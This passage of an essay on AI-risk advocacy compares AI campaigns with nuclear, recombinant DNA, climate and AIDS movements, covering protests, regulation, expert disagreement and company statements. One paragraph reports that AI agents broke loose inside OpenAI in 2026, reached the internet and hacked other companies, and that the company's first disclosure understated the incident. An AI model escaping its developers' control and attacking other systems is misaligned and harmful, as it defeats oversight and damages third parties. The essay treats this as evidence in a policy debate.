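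Peaceful disruption is a separate matter, though courts may punish it too. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, became the first person jailed for protesting against AI, according to *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026). She had helped organise a Stop AI blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to leave when police broke it up. The district attorney said the verdict rejected endangering public safety as a means to an end. The physicist Max Tegmark called the trial farcical because the executives who say their products might cause extinction are free. Jail made her protest a greater personal sacrifice, and on Lohmann's theory such a sacrifice is unusually informative when it comes from someone who wouldn't be expected to protest. Jail may also discourage others from joining such protests.

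Transformer suggests that an organised movement could reduce violence by giving frightened people something else to do. Decades of warnings about climate change, for example, have led to few attacks on oil executives. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because a larger movement also reaches more people who might become violent. Groups can at least avoid describing individual executives as the only obstacle to humanity's survival, and report threats to the police.

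### How AI differs from earlier causes

AI changes much faster than most things that movements have tried to regulate. The partial test ban came six years after SANE was founded, and climate campaigners got their law twelve years after their defeat. Vitalik Buterin says that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. This speed makes it more important to have proposals ready before an accident, and riskier to write technical details into law. The NIH could relax its guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence came in, but Europe's 2001 law on GM crops will govern gene-edited plants until 2028. Advocates may therefore do better to ask for a regulator who can update the rules. Moran's bill, for example, lets officials decide which models it covers. But a hostile administration could update the rules badly.

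Until recently, AI risk campaigners also had no equivalent of the Lucky Dragon, but they now have a partial one. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI began to disclose this only at the end of July, and in August a METR investigation showed that the incident was worse than the company had first implied. But a hacked company is evidence of a different harm from extinction. CeSIA's co-founder thinks an earlier scare about AI hacking made officials take cyberattacks more seriously, but not biological weapons or loss of control.

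The baby teeth survey suggests a way to narrow that gap. Volunteers in St. Louis gave scientists baby teeth in which to measure fallout, and incident reports could similarly give researchers a way to measure harm from AI. They might also give a movement the measure of progress that Leicht says it lacks. A rise in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, though, because models might have become more dangerous or companies might be reporting more honestly.

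Scientists disagree about AI more than biologists did at Asilomar. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Other experts reject such warnings. Virginia Dignum, who writes about AI governance, titled one essay "No, AI will not kill us all", and the rest of the title warns about handing control to companies without accountability. An official who wants to do nothing can therefore find a respectable expert who agrees. Advocates can reduce this problem by asking for measures that both kinds of expert support, such as outside scrutiny of companies.

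The AIDS activists also had leverage because researchers needed patients' cooperation. AI companies don't depend on protesters in that way, but they do depend on skilled staff. Wiblin estimates that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, so a few hundred employees acting together could matter more than a much larger march.

Rivalry between states makes AI resemble nuclear weapons more than eggs or AIDS drugs, so a worldwide halt would raise the same inspection problem. Wiblin notes that anyone pursuing superintelligence needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines, which are presumably harder to hide than a few missiles. But a government can also use these machines for ordinary business, so inspectors would have to know what was running on them. Rules on testing, reporting and whistleblowers are easier to adopt, since one country can do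 so without waiting for its rivals.

Perhaps the oddest difference is that the AI companies are asking for help to slow down. Dignum reports in *Thinking in Public* that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including chief executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort. Cynics suspect that the companies want to advertise their products as powerful or get smaller competitors banned. Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but executives can hold it and still prefer rules that suit them.

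Biologists after Asilomar and companies in the climate coalition USCAP wanted rules in general, but they or their trade associations fought particular bills. AI companies may do the same, especially if a bill lets someone else decide when they must stop. To test whether a company means what it signed, an adviser can ask it to support a specific clause, and a campaigner can then publish the answer.
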